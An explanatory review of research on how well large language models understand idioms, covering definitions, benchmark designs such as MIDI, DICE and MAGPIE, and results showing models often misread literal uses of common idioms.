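# Why idioms and other figurative language are harder than literal text for large language models

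## What is an idiom, and what counts as understanding one?

An idiom is a conventional phrase whose usual meaning is not the sum of its words' meanings. To "kick the bucket", for example, means to die, which nobody could work out from "kick" and "bucket" alone. *Decomposing Idioms* (Conger, 2025) cites an estimate of about 25,000 idioms in American English, roughly the number of single words an average adult knows. Idioms have long been a problem for programs that process language, and much recent research examines whether they are still harder than literal text for large language models. The answer depends on what a researcher counts as an idiom and what a model has to do to show that it understands one.

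### Idioms and their neighbours

The idiom "kick the bucket" has the figurative reading "die" and the literal reading "strike a pail with the foot". Several other kinds of expression also depart from literal meaning or have settled wording. A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as in "her inbox was a swamp". A speaker can coin a metaphor on the spot and a listener who has never heard it can still interpret it, whereas the meaning of an idiom is a convention that speakers have to learn. A simile states the comparison with "like" or "as", as in "her inbox was like a swamp". A proverb is a whole saying about a recurring situation, often giving advice, such as "the early bird gets the worm". A collocation is a group of words that habitually go together but mostly keep their ordinary meanings. Baldwin and Kim (2010), in *Multiword Expressions*, point out that "impeccable" goes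 readily with "credentials" while "spotless", a near-synonym, does not.

These boundaries are not sharp. When Conger asked native speakers to tell idioms from collocations whose words were just as strongly bound together, their answers fell along a continuum instead of into two groups. Researchers also define "idiom" differently. Sailer (2024), in the handbook chapter *Idioms*, counts "good morning" as one. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, include slang, proverbs and sayings in their six-language collection of idioms, which supplies several of the tests below. A model's score on an idiom test may therefore partly reflect how well it handles proverbs.

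Most idioms have fairly fixed wording. Sailer notes that "kick the pail" and "punt the bucket" do not mean "die", although their words are close substitutes for those in "kick the bucket". Some variation is possible, as "shatter the ice" keeps the meaning of "break the ice".

### Compositionality, decomposability and transparency

A phrase is compositional when a reader can build its meaning from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine, as with "purple car". Idioms are usually defined as phrases that are not compositional. Conger objects that this definition is too coarse, since a sarcastic remark also means something other than the sum of its words. This definition also obscures a difference between idioms that Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994) made central to the subject in *Idioms*.

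"Kick the bucket" means "die" only as a whole phrase, since no part of dying corresponds to the bucket. In "spill the beans", which means to reveal a secret, "spill" stands for revealing and "the beans" for the secret. An idiom whose figurative meaning can be divided among its words like this is called decomposable. An idiom can be decomposable without being guessable. Baldwin and Kim observe that these senses of "spill" and "beans" are not readily available outside the phrase, so only someone who already knows what the whole phrase means can see how the meaning divides.

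Whether an idiom is decomposable has some effect on its grammar. Decomposable idioms tend to behave like ordinary phrases, so a speaker can say "the beans were spilled" and still mean that a secret was revealed. "The bucket was kicked", by contrast, usually refers to a literal bucket. The rule has exceptions, though, and Sailer quotes a real one: "you never know when the bucket will be kicked".

Transparency is a separate matter. It is how easily someone can guess the figurative meaning from the words, which generally requires a visible link between the literal scene and the figurative sense. "Saw logs" means "snore", and for some speakers the link is plain because the two noises are alike; yet nothing in snoring corresponds to the logs. "Pull strings" is both transparent (a puppeteer controls a puppet that way) and decomposable, with "strings" standing for connections. Conger classes both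 "kick the bucket" and "spill the beans" as opaque, the opposite of transparent. The four examples fill the four possible combinations:

| | Decomposable | Not decomposable |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | pull strings | saw logs |
| Opaque | spill the beans | kick the bucket |

Some researchers don't separate the two properties. Feldman (2024), in *Idiom Processing in Non-Native Languages*, a review of research on second-language learners, treats them as one factor. Kim and colleagues had models rate idioms from 1 to 5 for "compositionality", but asked how far the meaning could be inferred from the components, which is closer to transparency as defined here. So "compositional idioms are easier" can mean different things in different papers.

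### One string, two readings

Many idioms also make sense when read literally. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) built a set of sentences using such idioms in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*. In "Carpenters recommend not to sand against the grain", the grain belongs to a piece of wood. In another sentence, a woman gives in out of duty, "but it still went against the grain", meaning that it ran counter to her inclinations. Only the context shows which meaning is right. An expression that can sensibly be read either way is an ambiguous idiom, or in the research literature a "potentially idiomatic expression".

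Some idioms have no usable literal reading. Conger's example is "funny bone", since no bone is funny. The proportion varies widely between collections. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers gather 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. On average, about 80% had a literal counterpart, but the figure was 100% for the Chinese idioms, 33% for the Yoruba ones and zero for the Vietnamese.

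### Why a system trained on prediction might have trouble

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates the probability of every possible next token at each position. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The model doesn't need a dictionary or a list of idioms. It learns about "bucket" from the contexts in which the word appears, which often involve water, mops or spades and occasionally a death. To predict what follows a phrase, the model combines information from the words in it, layer by layer. This works for most phrases because most are compositional, but combining the words in "kick the bucket" suggests a literal pail. The model needs a stored meaning for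 the whole phrase and a way to tell when that meaning applies.

This is only a reason to expect difficulty. Training on prediction also rewards memorizing whole strings, and fixed wording makes an idiom easy to complete. After "every cloud has a silver", the word "lining" is close to certain. But a model could supply "lining" without any understanding of what the saying means, much as people can finish a Latin motto without knowing Latin. So researchers have to test separately whether a model understands the meaning.

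### How researchers test for understanding

In the most common test, the model chooses an idiom's definition from a list. Kim and colleagues give five options for each idiom. For "every dog has its day", the right one is "everyone experiences success at some point in life". The four wrong options are meanings of other idioms in the collection, two chosen because they resemble the idiom's wording and two because they resemble its true meaning. The model answers each question three times, with the right option in a different position each time, and gets credit only if it is right all three times. Random guessing would earn credit on one item in 125, and always picking the second option would earn none.

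Small changes in the question alter what such a test measures. Almheiri and colleagues use four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning, and a wrong version of each. When the idiom appears in a sentence or a short dialogue, they ask what the phrase means, and the model has to determine which reading fits. When they remove the context, they ask for "the figurative meaning", which specifies the kind of answer required. In another version without context, they offer only the true figurative and literal meanings. Both answers are correct, so this version measures which reading the model chooses by default rather than its accuracy.

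Disambiguation is the task of deciding from context whether an ambiguous idiom is meant figuratively or literally. Mi and colleagues give the model a sentence such as the one about the carpenters and ask it to choose between two labels, "literal" and "figurative". They objected that the literal examples in earlier collections often altered the phrase, as in "He kicked the tin bucket angrily". A model can learn to label altered phrases as literal and score well while ignoring the context. They therefore kept the form of each idiom the same in both uses. Their collection has 402 idioms and 2,066 sentences, half of which use the idiom literally. In their strictest scoring, a model earns credit for an idiom only if it correctly labels every sentence containing that idiom.

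The rest of the sentence is not controlled. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones come from existing collections and average 28. A model could therefore use length or style as a clue to the label. Also, with only two labels, a model that always answered "figurative" would get half the items right, including every figurative one. Accuracy on literal and figurative items separately therefore matters more than total accuracy.

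A third kind of test checks whether a model recognises paraphrases. The model has to recognise that "the joke broke the ice" means nearly the same as "the joke eased the tension", and that "the ship broke the ice" means something different, although it shares more words with the first sentence. *IdioLink* (2026) makes this a search problem, in which a system must retrieve texts that express the same idea in figurative, literal or simplified wording. The test is hard because shared vocabulary, usually a fair guide to similar meaning, is misleading here.

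In translation tests, the model must convey an idiom's figurative meaning in another language. For example, Korean describes a very easy task as "eating rice cake lying down". On Kim and colleagues' scale, a literal translation scores one point, one that conveys the basic meaning with some flaws scores two, and one that conveys the meaning, context and cultural nuance scores three ("a piece of cake" might qualify). GPT-4o grades the translations, and unless someone supplies the idiom's meaning, the accuracy of its scores depends on how well it knows Korean idioms.

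Translating an idiom correctly does not always show understanding, either. Baldwin and Kim note that "in the red" has a word-for-word equivalent in Portuguese, *no vermelho*, while "in the black" becomes *no azul*, "in the blue". A system that translated word for word would get the first phrase right without understanding it.

Finally, a model can be asked to use an idiom appropriately. Kim and colleagues had models write example sentences for idioms, including a Korean one that literally means "to ride the walking foot" and describes a small child learning to walk. Aya-Expanse-32B, an open model, first wrote about a woman entering a room quietly and stepping around snow on the floor. When given the idiom's meaning, it wrote about a family's youngest starting to walk while the house filled with laughter. In its first sentence, the model seems to have tried to construct a meaning from "walking"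 and "foot". *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests use in Persian in two other ways. A model must distinguish real idioms and proverbs from plausible inventions, and must produce a real one that fits a given meaning.

These tests do not form a single scale. Choosing a definition requires only recognition, and a model that passes could still misread the idiom in a sentence or use it in the wrong one. Feldman describes similar divisions in tests for language learners, who may pick a meaning from a list, define an idiom in their own words or fill in a missing word. Filling in the word counts as active recall in a learner, but it is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model, which was trained to predict the next word.

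### Harder than what?

"Harder than literal text" can stand for at least three comparisons, and they can give different answers for the same model.

One comparison sets an idiom against a literal paraphrase. A model reads either "my grandfather kicked the bucket in May" or "my grandfather died in May", then answers a question about whether he is alive. More errors after the idiom would mean that the wording makes the sentence harder even when the meaning stays the same. This is probably the comparison most people have in mind when they say idioms are harder. It is difficult to isolate the effect of the idiom, because "died" is also shorter, more common and less colloquial, and any of these differences might explain a gap. *IdioLink* comes close to this comparison by setting different wordings of one idea side by side.

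Another compares figurative and literal uses of the same string, as Mi and colleagues and Almheiri and colleagues do. The literal use may be harder if a phrase nearly always appears in its figurative sense, because a model may apply that sense even to a real bucket. Averages over both uses can hide this. The Vietnamese items collected by Almheiri and colleagues are all figurative, so an overall score for Vietnamese is not comparable with one for Chinese, where every idiom also appears literally.

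The remaining comparison is between known and unknown idioms, without any literal text. Kim and colleagues call an idiom memorised if a model can supply its last word. For models whose internal probabilities they could inspect, they checked whether the first token of the right word was among the five most likely. They asked the other models five times and counted the idiom as memorised if at least one answer was right. They dropped English idioms of fewer than four words, which rules out "kick the bucket" and "spill the beans", and those whose ending was predictable from only the last few words before it. This left between 2,114 and 2,546 of the 9,766 English idioms, depending on the model.

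In studies of people, researchers more often ask about familiarity, meaning how well a speaker reports knowing a phrase. Feldman lists it separately from frequency, meaning how often the phrase appears in natural language. The last-word test measures neither directly. If a model defines memorised idioms better than unmemorised ones, that is evidence that stored knowledge of the phrase helps. It doesn't show whether an idiom the model knows well is any harder for it than an ordinary sentence.

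## How well do models know what idioms mean?

The best models of 2024 and 2025 make few mistakes when they choose an English idiom's definition from a list, and few on common idioms in many other languages. They are much worse at explaining idioms in their own words, at least in Bengali. Very few studies check whether an idiom is harder for a model than a literal sentence with the same content.

### English idioms from a dictionary

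Kim and colleagues built MIDAS, a collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish, each with its figurative meaning. The English idioms come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that volunteers write. Dictionary entries often explain how a phrase got its meaning, which could reveal the answer, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to shorten each definition to its core meaning. They gave it the definition without the idiom to keep it from adding information about the phrase from its training. A person with a background in English linguistics then checked the results.

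Kim and colleagues used an embedding model to find wrong options that resemble an idiom's wording or its meaning. An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They compared both the words of each idiom and its definition with the definitions of all the others. The words of "kick the bucket", for example, might match a definition that mentions kicking. Because English has many idioms for dying, the closest match to the definition "die" would often be a second right answer. They therefore discarded the closest 1% of definitions in each comparison and used the next two. In English, this removes more than a hundred candidates per comparison, so the wrong options are probably less confusing than they could have been.

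GPT-4o got credit for 91.1% of the English items, DeepSeek-V3 for 90.3%, Qwen2.5-32B for 83.7% and Aya-Expanse-32B for 81.7%. A model got credit only if it answered all three shuffled versions of a question correctly, so these figures can understate how often it chooses correctly on a single try. If GPT-4o got all three versions wrong on each of the 8.9% of items it failed, its accuracy on single tries was also 91.1%, but if it got only one version wrong on each, its accuracy was 97%.

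Kim and colleagues report no human score for the same questions. Few native speakers would know everything in Wiktionary, so a typical adult could well do worse than GPT-4o.

### Common idioms in 18 other languages

Almheiri and colleagues collected the idioms for their dataset, MIDI, from native speakers instead of dictionaries. The speakers chose idioms they considered familiar and in common use. The languages and dialects include Chinese, Russian, Tamil, Yoruba and four varieties of Arabic, but not English. Most have about a hundred idioms each. The speakers wrote the example sentences themselves so that the sentences could not have been in any model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the dialogues and answer options, which the speakers then revised. For Yoruba, Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) and Emirati Arabic, they had to rewrite nearly everything.

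In the version without context, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 89.3% of the time. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the three languages with the most digital text, they reached 98.8% and 97.8% respectively. Open models did worse. Gemma-3 27B scored 78.9% overall, Llama-3.3 70B scored 51.4%, and the larger of two Qwen-3 models scored 33.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

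These scores may overstate how many idioms the models know. Because the question asks for the figurative meaning, a model that does not know an idiom can still rule out the two literal options and guess correctly half the time. If the models did this for every idiom they did not know, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95% would mean that it knew about 90% of them, and GPT-5.2's 89% that it knew about 79%.

The other problem probably affects the weaker models. The instructions tell the model to answer "based on the context provided below", but this version provides none. Llama-3.3 70B scored only 38.6% in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, yet it picked the figurative meaning 87.5% of the time in the same languages when given a figurative sentence or dialogue. Context helps, but a gap that large suggests that the reference to missing context confused the model, so its low score is poor evidence that it didn't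 know the idioms.

No published idiom test appears to include a model released in 2026. Even *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues, September 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven other models from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) includes Gemini 3, which is among the newest models in any of these tests. It was one of the two best of seven models at paraphrasing Urdu idioms in English, but the scores were computed automatically from how closely each paraphrase resembled a reference, which makes it hard to tell how many idioms the model understood.

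Akter and colleagues' results show that such measures can be misleading. When the models were given five worked examples, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini had the best average score on automatic measures of its Bengali paraphrases, although it picked out an idiom's meaning only 29% of the time, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B came second on those measures, but native speakers gave its paraphrases 0.89 out of 2, on a scale where 1 means partly right or too literal.

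### Recognising a meaning and explaining it

A model can choose the right definition of an idiom it doesn't know. One question in Akter and colleagues' test is about a Bengali phrase that literally means "dried mango pulp made from jackfruit". The options are "now and then", "something seldom seen", "an impossible thing" and "directly, without a go-between". Someone who has never heard the phrase can still choose the correct answer, "an impossible thing", because mango pulp can't come from jackfruit. The wrong options are the meanings of other idioms picked at random, so many of them will be easy to rule out.

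The best model on these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 76% right. Akter and colleagues also wrote a version in which more than one option could be correct and the model had to list all the correct ones. On that version, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 55%, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 63% to 24%. Part of that drop is expected because there are more ways to be wrong, but the model also has to judge each of the four options separately instead of just picking the most plausible one.

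In *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*, Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models, in Bengali, what an ordinary speaker from Bangladesh would understand by each of 100 idioms, without giving them answers to choose from. Five specialists in Bengali linguistics scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. Scores ranged from 0 for a complete misunderstanding to 5 for a precise and complete explanation, and a purely literal explanation earned 1. Fifteen school and university students who took the same test averaged 83.4% of the available points, while the best model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 47.6%.

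Three models appear in both Bengali studies, though the versions of Kimi K2 may differ:

| Model | Choosing the one right option (Akter and colleagues) | Listing all the right options (Akter and colleagues) | Explaining freely (Sakhawat and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 55% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 48% | 22% |
| Kimi K2 | 71% | 52% | 16% |

The two studies used different idioms. Sakhawat and colleagues' experts favoured idioms in everyday use with subtle or complex meanings, so harder items must account for some of the drop in scores, but they don't obviously account for the spread between models. The three models are within five points of one another when they choose a single definition, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scores three times as high as Kimi K2 when they have to explain the idiom. On a multiple-choice test alone, all three would have seemed to know Bengali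 idioms about equally well.

Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations earned either full marks (38 idioms) or zero (46), and the other 16 averaged 3 points. A literal reading would have earned a point, so when the model didn't know an idiom, it usually gave some other wrong meaning. Someone relying on the model would find that harder to notice than a literal answer.

The wording of a question can also change how much a model seems to know. In *FFE-Hallu*, the Persian test that mixes real idioms and proverbs with invented ones, most models were almost perfect when asked "Is this real?" but did far worse when asked "Is this fake?". The gap was especially large for DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. A model with firm knowledge of which phrases exist should do about equally well on both questions. When asked to supply an idiom for a given meaning, the best model, GPT-4.1, produced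 a valid one about 60% of the time.

All of this evidence comes from Bengali and Persian. The drop from choosing a meaning to explaining it may well be smaller in English, where models have far more text to learn from. Kim and colleagues' English scores come only from multiple choice, so we can't use them to check this.

### Dictionary idioms and the idioms people use

A test built from a dictionary gives every idiom the same weight, however rare it is. In *An Idiom Benchmark for Turkish*, Çavuşoğlu and Çöltekin (2026) took 200 idioms from online dictionaries and looked them up in a large collection of web text. About 30% never occurred, though this is not an estimate for Turkish dictionaries as a whole, because they chose idioms from different frequency ranges. The most frequent idiom accounted for more than a fifth of all the occurrences. A model could therefore fail on a third of such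 a list and still seldom misread an idiom in ordinary text.

Wiktionary very likely also includes phrases that hardly anyone uses. If models make most of their mistakes on those phrases, GPT-4o's 91% understates how well it knows the English idioms that readers encounter.

Idiom lists can also omit expressions that people use. In *Investigating Robustness of Dialog Models to Popular Figurative Language Constructs*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2021) had two native speakers mark the figurative remarks in a collection of everyday English conversations. A list of 2,048 common idioms and a program that detects metaphors found only 31% of those remarks. Some of the rest were fresh metaphors or rhetorical questions, which no list of idioms would contain, so the figure is weak evidence about the coverage of dictionaries. But the researchers suspected that rare idioms were also among the misses.

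Almheiri and colleagues avoided phrases no longer in use by asking speakers for idioms. This method has its own bias, because the idioms people think of when asked are likely to be well known, and those will have appeared often in a model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95% is therefore best read as a score on well-known idioms.

### The same content in literal words

None of these scores sets an idiom against a literal paraphrase. Few studies make that comparison, and the clearest is from 2021.

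Jhamtani and colleagues had annotators write literal versions of the figurative remarks they had marked. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model further trained on this kind of conversation, then replied to both versions, and people rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. In one conversation, a speaker wants to make an admirer "face the music", and GPT-2 answered "let's rock and roll". When the remark was changed to say "bear the consequences of his actions", it answered "let's meet", which is not a very good reply but has nothing to do with music.

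Average ratings were 12% higher with literal wording when the figurative remark was the last one before the reply, and 14% higher when it could be anywhere in the conversation. In a second collection, with the original GPT, the increases were 17% and 20%. So figurative wording made the task harder for these models. Idioms made up 47% of the figurative cases in the first collection and metaphors most of the rest, but the ratings don't separate the two. GPT-2 is tiny by later standards, and the result can't be assumed to hold for a model that knows nearly every common idiom.

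*Generating Continuations in Multilingual Idiomatic Contexts* (2023) found a much smaller difference. Models including GPT-3 continued short English and Portuguese texts that used an expression either idiomatically or literally. Continuations of the literal texts scored slightly higher on all three automatic measures, and the paper concludes that idiomatic contexts are not necessarily harder for this task. However, the study compared two uses of an expression rather than an idiom with its paraphrase.

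Çavuşoğlu and Çöltekin tested more recent models and came closer to the right comparison. They gave each model a Turkish sentence containing an idiom and a second sentence, and asked whether the second must be true if the first is. Half the time the second sentence was a literal paraphrase, and otherwise it was a similar-looking sentence that didn't follow from the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 53% of the time and GPT-4o 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

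GPT-4o scored 72% on Kim and colleagues' Turkish questions, where guessing would score under 1%, which suggests that these models understand at least some Turkish idioms. The larger models in the entailment test usually answered "entailment" whatever the second sentence was, which alone would bring their scores close to 50%. The test has no pairs in which both sentences are literal. If the models had scored 53% on those as well, the trouble would lie with the task or the prompt and not with the idioms.

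*IdioLink* pairs idioms with paraphrases on a larger scale, with 107 English idioms and 10,700 short texts, but it tests embedding models of the kind used in search engines, not chat models. For each query that uses an idiom figuratively, 60 texts in the collection express the same idea. With the plain query, only 37.5% of the top results from the best of 24 models were right, averaged over figurative and literal queries. The best result rose to 59.1% when the researchers pointed out the phrase, told the model to work out which sense it had, and used only the part of its output for that phrase. So the models could represent more of the meaning than they did in an ordinary search. Because the main scores average over both kinds of query, they don't show how much of the remaining difficulty is due to idioms.

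*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a contrary result, although for metaphors rather than idioms. Models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B seemed to do better on sentences containing metaphors than on literal versions that a program had written. This surprised the researchers, who ask whether the models understand metaphor or rely on cues such as words shared between the sentences they have to compare. Rewriting a sentence can remove some of those shared words, which would make the literal version harder for a reason unrelated to metaphor.

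## Can models tell when an idiom is meant literally?

In tests that use the same idioms both literally and figuratively, models often do worse on the literal uses, as if they handled "kick the bucket" better when it means "die" than when someone really kicks a pail. Figurative language is therefore not simply harder for them than literal language. In some languages, the best models tested recognise nearly every figurative use of a common idiom but miss more than half of the literal ones.

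### The same idioms used both ways

Almheiri and colleagues put most of the idioms in MIDI into four contexts: a sentence and a short dialogue that use the idiom figuratively, and a sentence and a short dialogue that use it literally. One Yoruba idiom is literally a question about whether something is fish or crab, and figuratively a question about whether it is positive or negative. In the sentence that uses it literally, a speaker asks which of the two someone would like with a meal, so the correct answer about the phrase's meaning is the literal one.

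The table shows how often two models chose correctly, with the languages grouped by how much digital text they have:

| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (Chinese, Japanese, Russian) | 97.0% | 35.2% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource | 97.2% | 76.8% | 99.2% | 72.1% |
| Low-resource | 86.7% | 58.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% |

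GPT-5.2 must have followed the context at least some of the time to score 35% on the literal questions, because a model that always chose the figurative meaning would get them all wrong. Its score was still only 10 percentage points above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

Oddly, the literal scores are lowest in the languages with the most text, where models usually do best. Perhaps the better a model has learned an idiom's usual meaning, the more often it applies that meaning where the literal one is intended. The medium-resource languages don't fit this explanation neatly, because GPT-5.2 picked out 94% of the figurative meanings there without context and still got 77% of the literal uses right. All the literal items in that group are in Indonesian or Emirati Arabic, and different people wrote the items for each language, so the literal uses may just be clearer in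 some languages than in others. Almheiri and colleagues say that MIDI is better suited to finding broad patterns than to making closely matched comparisons between languages.

### What models assume without context

When the test gave no context, so that both the figurative and the literal meaning were correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative one 89.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 77.4% of the time. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, chose it 48.9% of the time, close to an even split. Mixtral was also the most accurate of the nine models on literal uses in context. Across all the languages, it got 64.4% of them right, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.2 and 50.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On figurative uses, it got only 50.8% right, compared with 96.4% for Gemini.

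Without context, choosing the figurative meaning is reasonable because people mostly use idioms figuratively. Native speakers might well make the same choice, though the study has no human figures for the version without context. The choice is a fault only when the model sticks to it even though the context points to the literal meaning. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) examines competition between the two readings inside the model, which could explain this figurative bias.

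Almheiri and colleagues conclude that a strong figurative bias impairs literal comprehension, and that Mixtral is more sensitive to contexts that call for a literal reading. Their figures give only weak support for either claim, and much of the apparent link between bias and literal comprehension depends on Mixtral. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5.2 differed by 12 points in how often they chose the figurative meaning by default, but all three scored between 50% and 54% on literal uses. A 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had no figurative bias but got only 38.8% of the literal uses right.

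Context seems to have changed Gemini's answers far more than Mixtral's. Gemini chose the literal meaning 10.3% of the time without context and 50.8% of the time when the context was literal, while Mixtral went from 51.1% to 64.4%. The comparison is rough because one version of the test has two options and the other has four. Mixtral probably did well on literal uses because it was less inclined to read idioms figuratively. It also seems to have recognized fewer of the idioms, and a model that doesn't recognize a phrase as an idiom will most likely read it literally.

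*IdiomX* (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, specifically to label phrases as figurative or literal, and found a much milder bias. The model mislabeled literal uses as figurative only slightly more often than it made the opposite mistake.

### How people do on the same questions

Native speakers of nine of the languages answered MIDI's questions for a random tenth of the idioms and averaged 94%. The best proprietary model in each language, either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 81%. Choosing the better model for each language makes this comparison generous to the models.

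Most of the gap comes from literal uses. People got 97% of the figurative questions and 89% of the literal ones right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% and 59% on the same questions. In Russian, people got 98% of the literal questions right and Gemini got 30%. The Russian sample was a tenth of the idioms, only about 21, so another sample could give quite different figures, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

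Some of the answer options are flawed. They were created alongside the dialogues, after the example sentences. Because some phrases have several possible literal readings, especially in Japanese, the literal option might fit the dialogue but not the sentence. Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it may help explain why scores are lower on sentences than on dialogues. The human results in Japanese are consistent with this explanation, since people answered every dialogue question correctly but only 78% of the sentence questions.

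Poorly fitting options don't seem to be the main reason for the low literal scores, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly on the literal dialogues, where the options should have fitted. Their scores on these dialogues can be roughly estimated from the published averages for the three high-resource languages. GPT-5.2 got 67.1% of all the dialogue questions right, and about half of those questions were literal. If it got every figurative one right, it got about 34% of the literal ones. Its figurative score over sentences and dialogues together was 97%, so it must have got at least 94% of the figurative dialogues right, and therefore at most 40% of the literal ones. The same calculation puts Gemini 2.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. For Gemini, the poorly fitting options may account for several points, but they leave most of the gap between it and people unexplained.

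The wording of the question may also cause some errors. The prompt includes an instruction to use the context, but the question is "What does the phrase … mean?" Someone who has just read about a carpenter sanding against the grain might take this as a request for the idiom's usual meaning. People mostly didn't make that mistake, but if models did, some of their errors came from misreading the question, and they may still have recognized that the phrase was meant literally.

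### When the wording gives the answer away

English tests usually check more directly whether a model can tell if a sentence uses an idiom figuratively or literally. Haagsma, Bos and Nissim (2020) built the largest collection of examples, *MAGPIE*. They took idioms from dictionaries and used a program to search for them, mainly in the British National Corpus, a large body of British writing and speech. Online workers then labelled each example. According to *Sign of the Times* (2024), the collection has 56,622 examples, 70% figurative and 28% literal, so a model that always answered "figurative" would be right 70% of the time.

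Haagsma and colleagues wanted to find idioms in all their forms, so their program accepted passives, changes of article and extra words, as in "spill all the beans". According to Mi and colleagues, most of MAGPIE's literal examples alter the phrase in ways like these, so models can use the altered wording as a shortcut for identifying literal uses.

Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) tested this most directly in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*. They trained one version of BERT, an early language model, to label MAGPIE's examples from the whole sentence, and another to label them from the phrase alone. The second task should be impossible if the answer depends on context. They scored both versions by F1, averaged over the two labels. The F1 for a label combines the share of its examples that the model finds with how often the model is right when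 it uses that label.

BERT scored 94.8 with whole sentences and 91.1 with only the phrase. This may partly be because some idioms are nearly always figurative and others nearly always literal, so BERT could learn the usual label for each one. Boisson and colleagues therefore ran the test again with idioms that BERT had not seen in training. The scores fell to 87.7 with the sentence and 79.9 without it. Always answering "figurative" would score about 43 by this measure, so even an unfamiliar phrase carried a lot of information about its label. Changes in wording are the most likely source of that information, though the choice of words may have helped too. When the researchers hid the phrase instead, BERT scored 78.4 from the rest of the sentence. Because either clue alone can produce a fairly good score, a high score on MAGPIE doesn't show which one a model used.

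These results apply to a model that learned from MAGPIE's own examples. A chat model without such training would have to learn the shortcut elsewhere, but it might have already seen the answers. MAGPIE and its labels are public, and *Sign of the Times* warns that newer models may have encountered them in training.

### Keeping the phrase the same

Mi and colleagues built a collection, DICE, to remove this clue. They began with 783 idioms and asked GPT-4 to write three literal sentences for each without changing the idiom's wording. Four people with university training in linguistics checked the 2,349 sentences and accepted 1,033, covering 402 of the idioms. One accepted sentence was "the kids were excited to see the old locomotive blow off steam".

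The annotators judged 465 of the rejected sentences figurative, a fifth of everything GPT-4 had written. For "turn a blind eye", for example, GPT-4 wrote about a supervisor ignoring safety hazards, which is the idiom's figurative meaning. This looks like figurative bias in a writing task, although a person would also struggle to find a natural literal use for some of these phrases.

For each idiom, Mi and colleagues then took as many figurative sentences as there were literal ones, drawing on MAGPIE and a collection of noun compounds. Every idiom in DICE therefore has two, four or six sentences, about five on average. Because the idiom is worded the same way in both kinds of sentence, a model can't tell them apart by that wording, though it might still use the differences in length and style.

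DICE has two measures of how consistently a model handles each idiom. For lenient consistency, a model earns half a point for an idiom if it labels all the figurative sentences correctly and another half if it labels all the literal sentences correctly. For strict consistency, it earns one point only if it labels every sentence correctly. Both scores are averaged over all the idioms. A model that always answered "figurative" would get 50% on the lenient measure and zero on the strict one.

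The next table gives the two halves of the lenient score separately, along with the strict score. Each figure is an average over three wordings of the question.

| Model | All figurative sentences right | All literal sentences right | All sentences right (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 93.2% | 24.5% | 21.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 44.4% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 71.1% | 48.6% |
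| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.5% | 80.0% | 60.4% |

Mi and colleagues say that models tend toward figurative interpretations. This is clearly true of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did slightly better on the literal sentences. Those two models date from 2024, so the results can't show how the best current models would score.

The study also reports "figurative accuracy" and "literal accuracy", but these columns behave like F1 scores. Flan-T5-Small labelled almost everything literal and got every literal sentence right, so its accuracy on those sentences must have been 100%, yet the table gives 66.7%. A model that finds every literal sentence but is wrong half the time when it labels a sentence literal would have an F1 score of 66.7%. The columns for GPT-4o (87.1 and 87.3) and Llama 3.1 405B (88.6 and 88.3) are therefore not the shares of figurative and literal sentences that the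 models got right, and the consistency scores are a safer guide to bias.

### What a strict score of 60% means

Llama 3.1 405B labelled 88% of the sentences correctly but was right on every sentence for only 60% of the idioms. Mi and colleagues regard drops like this as evidence that models rely on "shallow heuristics" and don't use context effectively. They argue that a model that understood the context would do about as well on the strict measure, which requires every sentence for an idiom to be right, as on the others.

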